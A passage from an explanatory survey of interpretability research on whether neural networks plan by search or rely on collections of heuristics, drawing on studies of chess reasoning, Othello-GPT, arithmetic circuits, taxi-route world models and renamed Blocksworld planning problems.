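The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, it was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. In the example, a γ of 0.2 is enough to put Y ahead, by 1.8 to 1.6, so deep lines may have some influence in those three models.

The myopic rule's formula also counts the opponent's threats, so it can detect some dangers that a search would find one move later. Models that gave more weight to these threats won more often.

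### Removing parts of the reasoning

The fitted rules establish only an association, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. They removed selected paragraphs and made each model choose again from the remaining text, without further reasoning. In every case, they removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Doing only this changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they removed more:

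| Also removed | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, except paragraphs only about first moves or only about replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| The largest branch for another move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice of move, although two of the models usually picked the same move even without any of the supporting analysis. Most of the effect comes from the paragraphs about first moves. Also restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

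This is good evidence that the final choice depends on the shallow text. But a paragraph that mentions only a first move can still contain a verdict, such as "this move wins", and the model may have reached that verdict by writing out a deeper line. Deleting the line afterwards leaves the verdict in place. A stricter experiment would delete the deeper line before the model writes its verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

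Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models might ignore deep lines. Attention may be poor at passing values back through a long text, or the models may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring deep lines could also be sensible if a model often makes mistakes about distant positions. All the evidence comes from one game, and the reasons could differ elsewhere.

A written tree can thus contain separate branches, each with its own later moves, and still have little effect on the decision. Similarly, heuristics in Leela sometimes override a winning line that the network has found in its activations. Readers can see the lines in written reasoning, but they cannot tell from the text alone whether a line determined the choice.

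## Othello and arithmetic: many narrow rules without search

Predicting legal moves in a board game requires no look-ahead, because legality depends only on the current position. The network still has to handle many candidates at once, since most positions allow several moves. Similarly, a network doing addition has to rank hundreds of possible answers, but none leads to a further step it could explore. These two tasks are the strongest cases for the heuristic account.

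### The legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. Its input is the list of moves so far, without the board position. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, such as 10% each if there are ten. The network's top prediction is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

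*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg) found that simple probes can read the colour of each disc from the network's activations. Editing this information changes the network's behaviour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned similar representations of the board.

These results don't explain how the network works out the board or uses it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues, looked for the rules the network uses to do both.

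### One rule on a board

The network labels discs from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine" or "theirs". One neuron in an early layer implements this rule:

If the last move was to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

An earlier neuron inhibits this neuron when B4 is empty, which supplies one of the rule's conditions. The rule doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start.

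The table shows two invented positions in which Black plays at A4. White moves next, so "theirs" means black.

| Position | A4 | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the move | empty | white | white | black |
| First, after the move | black | black | black | black |
| Second, before the move | empty | black | white | black |
| Second, after the move | black | black | white | black |

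In the first position, Black traps the discs on B4 and C4, and the rule gives the right result. In the second, Black's move is legal because it traps discs in another direction, but it traps nothing in this row because the disc next to A4 is already black. The rule applies anyway and wrongly marks C4 as "theirs". When the neuron makes this kind of mistake, later layers correct the colours, so the network takes longer to get them right.

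The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The network's estimates for individual squares also rise and fall repeatedly in the first five layers, as one would expect if many rough rules were correcting one another. But the researchers described only one such rule for colours in detail. Their best guess is that the network learned a collection of independent heuristics, though they can't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

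### From board patterns to legal moves

The evidence for the second stage is broader. The researchers list 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. For example, G1 is legal if F1 holds an opponent's disc and E1 one of the player's own. Many neurons in the second half of the network are active almost exactly when the board contains one of a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in just three layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, with an F1 score above 0.99.

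Each neuron adds to the logit of its move, and the logits of several moves can rise at the same time. The network can therefore list legal moves without comparing them or representing what would happen after each one.

When the researchers removed pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, counting from 0, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities of other moves barely changed. The effect may be small because other neurons support the same move, or because the network also uses a mechanism that the researchers did not find.

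Removing pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower that probability. The researchers suggest that this helps to even out the probabilities of legal moves. A move supported by three patterns might otherwise receive more probability than a move supported by only one, although both are equally legal.

The heuristic account would have been doubtful if few neurons had matched particular patterns, or if removing one component had disrupted the same kind of capture all over the board. To show that the network searches, an experimenter would have to find activations that represent the position after a candidate move and show that the predictions depend on them. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such activations.

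### Arithmetic by small votes

Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game, so it might be a poor guide to general language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar collection of rules in four such models, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Their main example is Llama 3 8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as one token.

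They used activation patching to find the components that matter for problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers are needed, roughly 1.5% of the total. The researchers sorted them by what activates them:

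| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The second number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 5 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same, which in subtraction favours the answer 0 |
| Several results | The answer to a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the logits of suitable answers directly, while others provide information for later layers. A simplified example shows how a few direct rules can single out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Suppose that each rule adds 2 to the logit of every answer it fits, and that only four answers are possible:

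| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 78% |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10.5% |
| 157 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10.5% |
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1% |

No single rule identifies the answer, but the sum of the rules' contributions ranks all four candidates. The model only adds up these contributions and never extends a candidate, even though the ranking looks as if it came from comparing them.

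### How much the rules explain

Nikankin and colleagues tested the components they had found by replacing the activations of all other components with their averages and measuring how close the correct answer's logit came to the highest logit. By this measure, the selected components account for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on problems it normally solves. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. However, they defined the rule types by looking at the neurons, and they required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the rule predicted would activate it.

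Two ablation experiments provide a stronger test. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. In the second, they used the rules to predict which neurons a particular problem would need. Removing those neurons did far more damage than removing the same number whose rules did not apply. Equal damage would have refuted the account, because it would have shown that the rules don't identify what the model uses.

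The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. On problems it got wrong, the applicable neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on problems it got right, even though more neurons applied on average.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, describe a rule with a more predictable weakness. When a model writes a sum from left to right, each digit may depend on a carry from digits it has not yet written. The models they studied seem to use a rule that looks only one digit ahead for this carry. In 347 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units. A model that checks only the tens can't determine whether the answer begins with 5 or 6. The rule works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for adding more than two, where carries are more complicated.

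### A rough size and a last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines partial answers. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit: a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

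The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It is active in problems written as sums, but also in tables of costs and astronomical measurements, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, a year Haiku can compute by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9. Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is in the same decade but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The two-path account would have been wrong if the swap had not changed the last digit or had also changed the decade. A narrow rule can therefore be useful in many kinds of text.

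### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add numbers with a single procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. According to their account, each model represents a number a by its size and its positions on four circles:

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

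Each circle works like a clock face that starts again after T numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Numbers on the clock face | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

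The last clock alone gives the answer here, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would produce 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers on the clock with 10 numbers are 36° apart, so the model can take the approximate size from one clock and the exact last digit from the other, much as Haiku combines its two paths. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, similarly found that the feed-forward layers mainly approximated the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly worked out properties such as whether it was odd or even.

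Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their formula by replacing GPT-J's activations for a number with the values the formula predicts. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The formula also worked for numbers left out of the fit. The same kind of formula described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons well enough to preserve about 75% of their performance.

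The researchers identified the layers that perform the crucial step, turning the angles for the two numbers into the angle for their sum, but they could not determine how those layers do it.

GPT-J's mistakes show how the clocks can rank several answers. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. The model's logits tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so for 36 + 59 it would give high logits to 85 and 105 as well as to the correct answer, 95. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the low answers, which were not especially common when the last digits required a carry. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports a similar pattern in sums of seven numbers, where most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100.

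### One algorithm or many rules

The two accounts of arithmetic conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the clock with 10 numbers can be most active for answers that end in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern rule. Their ablations would reduce accuracy on the expected problems whichever account is correct.

The studies also used different problems and prompts. Nikankin and colleagues gave GPT-J additions with numbers up to 300 and no instructions, and it solved 23% of them. In the other study, the sums were smaller and the prompt included an instruction to output only a number, and GPT-J solved 80.5%.

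Removing the clock representation from a layer of GPT-J did about as much damage as removing all of that layer's activations for a number. This is good evidence that the model's rules rely on a shared representation, but many separate rules could still use it. The evidence for rotation is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The formula fits the answer less well there, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses modified algorithms. But Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports that the same model finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 on circular representations and converting 14 to February. This suggests that the model reuses part of its addition mechanism to calculate months.

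In a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one reader points out that a standard circuit for adding binary numbers consists entirely of simple local operations, so someone who examined them one by one could mistake the circuit for a collection of unrelated rules. The reader suggests that it is more useful to consider the rules one algorithm if a short description can generate all of them.

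The later study *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* gives a description of this kind. The rules it gives for changing colours all have the same form and differ in the square, the direction and the number of discs to flip. If the network applied this form correctly everywhere, "many rules" and "one algorithm run in parallel" would both describe it accurately. The neuron for A4 doesn't fit the form exactly, because it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4.

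The network may have to work in parallel, because updating the board one move at a time could take 60 steps, far more than its eight layers allow. Another reader points out that the network also can't build on the finished board from the previous move, because that board is ready only in the later layers, too late for the earlier layers that compute the current one. Rough rules that correct one another may therefore be close to the best solution for a network of this design.

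A model can use one algorithm that is not a search. Rotation is a general method for adding numbers, but it never extends one candidate answer and compares it with another. A search can also consist of narrow rules. The kernels in the Sokoban network are simple local rules that together carry out much of a search, so finding simple rules in individual neurons does not rule out search.

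## Whether planning found in one domain carries over to another

Llama 3.1 8B seems to reuse part of its addition mechanism to calculate months, but addition is not a search. The usual argument is that a search would carry over to new domains at least as easily as addition does, because the same procedure works on any candidates, whereas heuristics are tied to their domain. On this view, there is reason to expect general planning ability in a network that searches and to doubt it in one that relies on a collection of heuristics.

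The argument treats search as a single skill, but a network needs several skills to carry one out.

### The parts of a search

A search needs a proposer that supplies candidates, a model that predicts what follows from each, a scorer that rates the results, and a selector that keeps the best. The table shows what each part would have to do in two domains.

| Part | Finishing a couplet | Writing a short program |
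|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Suggest words that rhyme with the first line | Suggest operations, such as sorting a list |
| Model of what follows | Work out which words can lead up to the rhyme | Work out what each variable contains after each step |
| Scorer | Judge sense, rhythm and rhyme | Judge whether the program returns the right answer |
| Selector | Keep the candidate with the highest value | Keep the candidate with the highest value |

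Of the proposer, scorer and selector, only the selector does the same job in verse and in code. A network that searches well in verse, and whose selector also works on code, can therefore still fail at a programming task. In one such task, Gemma had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. For the digits 3, 9 and 5, sorting them in descending order gives 953, while picking the largest digit gives only 9. If the proposer never generates the sorting program, the selector can only choose among worse ones. If the proposer does generate it but the scorer can't evaluate code, both programs may receive the same score, and the selector has to choose between them at random.

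Even the selector may not carry over in practice. Picking the strongest option is a general principle, but in the Sokoban network, the weights that let one direction suppress another connect channels for specific directions, such as "down" and "right", so they can't choose between rhymes. Some parts are specialized even within a domain. In Leela, for example, some attention heads matter only for certain patterns of moves.

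The effects of actions can also be much harder to learn to predict in one domain than in another. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du et al., 2026) studies whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check long ones. In one example, each action either adds a ball of some colour to a bag or removes all balls of that colour. If the rules allow adding red only when the bag has none, and removing it only when it has some, a transformer can tell whether the bag contains red by counting additions and removals. If both actions are allowed at any time, counting is not enough, because the order matters. After two additions and one removal, the bag contains red if an addition came last, but not if the removal did. The transformer then has to find the last action that affected red, and the theory predicts that it will not learn to do this reliably for plans longer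 than those in training.

The opposite mistake is to treat many heuristics as one general ability. Language models train on verse, code, chess games and travel directions, and could learn separate heuristics for each. An evaluator may see such a model succeed in 20 familiar domains even though it has no shared planning mechanism. Gemma 2 2B planned in some programming tasks but improvised the carrot couplet, so it doesn't treat all domains alike. The task also affects how far ahead a small model's activations carry information.

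A network can therefore fail in a new domain even if it performs a real search, or succeed in many domains without searching. The most informative tests change some parts of a task and keep the rest the same.

### Chess with unfamiliar positions and goals

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the move that the chess engine Stockfish rates best. They took about 528 million positions for training and removed those with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and those where a player has two bishops on same-coloured squares. They then tested the model on such positions and on others that could not have appeared in training. The model chooses each move in one forward pass, without written reasoning, and nothing prevents it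 from choosing an illegal move.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

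The rules for moving pieces carried over almost completely, but the quality of the moves varied a lot. Part of that variation comes from measuring quality by agreement with Stockfish's first choice. A puzzle has one good move, but a starting position has several, so a model can play well there without matching Stockfish.

Whole games avoid this problem. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of a conventional engine. It finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Fischer Random Chess, which shuffles the starting position. It came last in Horde, though 96% of its moves there were legal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

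In Horde, Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate, so the scorer has to evaluate positions differently. The model won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, so it did better with the new goal than with the unusual army. But capturing pieces also usually helps in ordinary chess, which could explain many of Black's wins without any adaptation to the new goal.

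The amount of transfer also depends on the opponent. On Lichess, where the model played people and bots, its rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in the shuffled version. The researchers suggest that human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings when the pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish searches as before. The rating of an earlier chess transformer with 9 million parameters, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), fell from 2054 to 1539 when it played the shuffled version against bots.

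These tests don't show whether the networks search. A network that looks ahead could play Horde badly because its scorer was trained on ordinary positions, but so could a network that relies on rules about familiar openings and attacks.

### Routes after a detour

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan could recover from a closed street by planning again from the new position, as a driver with a map can. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models write a route one turn at a time, with no other reasoning.

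A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then introduced detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one at a fixed rate, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid routes for this model and for one trained on random walks.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
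|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in training averaged about 41 tokens, so a detour rate of 1% would interrupt roughly a third of them. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made the first model fail.

The model trained on random walks did much better, but its routes still included impossible turns. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from these routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the true map.

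Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same model's activations. They could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. When they used features for random intersections instead, it did so in 8%.

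The errors came mainly from the model losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and late in a long ride, the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for another one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move in the hardest detour test, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

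The model trained on shortest routes does lack a good map. The same method identified only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Both models fail when they face enough detours, but for different reasons.

The model trained on random walks chooses among legal turns using what the researchers call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The compass is a heuristic because it favours turns towards the destination without working out where each one leads. It also helps with detours, since the model can recompute the direction from any position as long as it can track its position. Robust behaviour in new situations therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is searching.

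### What a trained model brings to a new task

A detour leaves the task the same. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task itself to see what models would bring to it. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, until its predictions of orbits were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

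F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A model that had used this law to predict orbits should need little help to predict forces. The researchers fitted formulas to its force predictions in five samples of solar systems. They found a different formula each time, and none resembled Newton's law. Three of the five didn't depend on distance at all.

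Experiments with Othello gave a similar result. The researchers trained models on games, then on small datasets that labeled each board 0 or 1. A model that represents the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer did so 70% of the time, no more often than a network trained only on the small datasets. The models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards had the same legal next moves. Predicting the next move doesn't require distinguishing between such boards.

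These tasks don't involve planning, but they bear on the second part of a search, the model of what follows. That model may contain just enough for the predictions it was trained on and be of little use for a new purpose. The researchers say their models behave as if they had learned task-specific heuristics. However, probes can recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations, so a network can contain information that further training doesn't use.

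### Planning problems with renamed actions

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a hand moves one block at a time to build given stacks. Researchers can rename the actions and conditions without changing the problem. In the version quoted in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), picking up a block becomes "attack", a free hand becomes "harmony" and holding a block becomes "pain". Renaming doesn't make the problem harder for a conventional planning program, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about how people stack blocks, which may have helped it guess the next action.

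Early models depended heavily on ordinary names. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading names on the benchmark *PlanBench* (2022), and 12 of 600 with random ones. When the problems were written in a formal planning language, it solved 106 with ordinary names and 3 with misleading ones, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). For comparison, 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for an ordinary Blocksworld problem.

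Models trained to reason in text before they answer did much better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* was an early evaluation of one such model, OpenAI's o1. A fuller evaluation, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is more recent and covers much harder problems. It uses 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and a second version of the tasks with all names replaced by random strings. The models could reason in text but could not use tools. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

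| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro barely depends on the names, so knowledge of the words can't explain most of its success. But its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, though it never recognised the remaining four. Renaming lowered its total by 7 in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why renaming had so little effect, which is fairly good evidence of an ability that covers several domains.

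That ability may not come from a search inside the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens, so it had room to try out many actions in text. It also used heuristics in Blocksworld, where it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which works without comparing alternatives.

A small model trained to write plans directly showed almost no transfer to new domains. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems and solutions from ten domains. It then wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and for none of the 500 problems in two others. Training with random names did not help, nor did rewarding the model for plans that a checking program accepted.

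A score of zero doesn't show whether a model fails at proposing actions or at choosing among them, because a single impossible action makes a whole plan invalid. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) offers a clue from another trained planner, which tended to ignore the new rules and write the original actions when given the renamed version of Blocksworld. That planner was failing to propose suitable candidates, which even perfect selection could not fix.

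### Behaviour and mechanism

The taxi models show why a behavioural test can't identify a mechanism. One model had an accurate internal map, although the map reconstructed from its routes was badly distorted. Inferring behaviour from a mechanism is also unsafe. A smaller model trained on random walks had an equally accurate map and succeeded in 77.5% of rides in the hardest detour test, compared with 63.1% for the larger one. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the gap to how reliably each model keeps track of its position. Similarly, Leela can find a winning line and still play a safer move.

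Short-sighted output could have causes other than a weak planning mechanism. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) argues that prompts written by people leave a model uncertain about which continuation to plan for, and that its plans settle as it reads more of its own text. The researchers had two models list random human heights and used the models' activations to predict numbers eight tokens ahead. The predictions became much more accurate as the lists grew. But the models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repetition, and a repetitive list is easy to predict even if the model isn't planning.

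### An intervention across domains

Researchers could test for shared planning machinery directly by finding the components that select among candidates in one domain and disrupting them in another. For verse and code, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Find couplets for which a language model represents two possible endings, each with its own line, and chooses between them by how well the lines work. Identify the components that make the choice, and check that disrupting them changes the ending but leaves both candidates in the activations.
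2. Collect programming tasks for which the model considers two approaches, only one of which works. Add control tasks that allow only one approach.
3. Ablate the verse components while the model writes code. If they also select programs, the model should choose the wrong approach more often but still solve the control tasks.
4. Patch in the activations of these components from a couplet where the other candidate won. If they carry a general signal about which candidate to prefer, the choice of program should change too.
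5. Repeat the experiment from code to verse, and ablate other components of similar size for comparison.

The control tasks are needed because some components support nearly everything a language model writes, and ablating one of these would harm both verse and code without showing that it selects anything. If only the patching step failed, that would be weak evidence against a shared selector, since the model might encode its candidates differently in each domain. If ablation changed the choice of rhyme but never the choice of program, the selectors would probably be separate, although another component could have compensated for the ablated one in code.

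The interventions in Leela, the Sokoban networks and the taxi models were each limited to one domain. Maar and colleagues steered both rhymes and answers to questions, but they computed the vectors for each separately. Nainani and colleagues studied a poem and programs in the same model but did not test whether the features from one affected the other.

Researchers have traced a last-digit feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in two kinds of text, sums and journal citations. This is a partial precedent for tracing planning across domains, because the feature computes part of an answer and doesn't select among candidates.

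The first step may be the hardest. The rhyme studies have not yet shown that a model scores whole lines, so models may not use a selector of this kind when writing verse. Chess, for example, offers stronger evidence of competing lines of play, but starting there would require a language model that also plays chess well without written reasoning.

### Inferring general planning ability

An evaluator who finds planning in one domain has evidence about that domain and perhaps its close variants. Even within formal planning problems, there may be more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 questions of eight types to models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some questions ask which actions are possible and what they change, while others ask whether a situation is reachable or which facts every successful plan must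 make true along the way. The best simple description of the results gave each model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If a model's first ability exceeds the first difficulty by 3 and its second ability falls short of the second difficulty by 2, the two factors are 95% and 12%, and the probability of a correct answer is 11%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, so that only the sum of the differences mattered, the probability would be 73%.

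Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. In another condition, the models kept files of situations to explore, situations already visited and dead ends, as a search program would. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup did no better with it than with ordinary written reasoning, so keeping the records of a search evidently doesn't enable a model to do the other parts. The evidence for two abilities is moderate, since a description with two abilities correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a description with one.

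Evaluators can look for the part of planning a model lacks by supplying the other parts. If a model fails at programming tasks but succeeds when given a list of possible approaches, its proposer is probably weak. If it also needs to be told what each approach would return, it is weak at predicting results too. Qwen3-8B's failure on Kim and colleagues' hidden trees suggests a weak selector, because the environment supplied both the candidates and their scores.

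Renaming is easy to add to such tests. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) points out that two models can have similar scores on ordinary planning problems but rely on the meanings of words to very different degrees. The renamed problems should also come from newly invented domains, since a model may recognise an old one by its structure. Evaluators should run each test with and without written reasoning, because a model that works out a plan over thousands of tokens may be unable to do so in a single forward pass.
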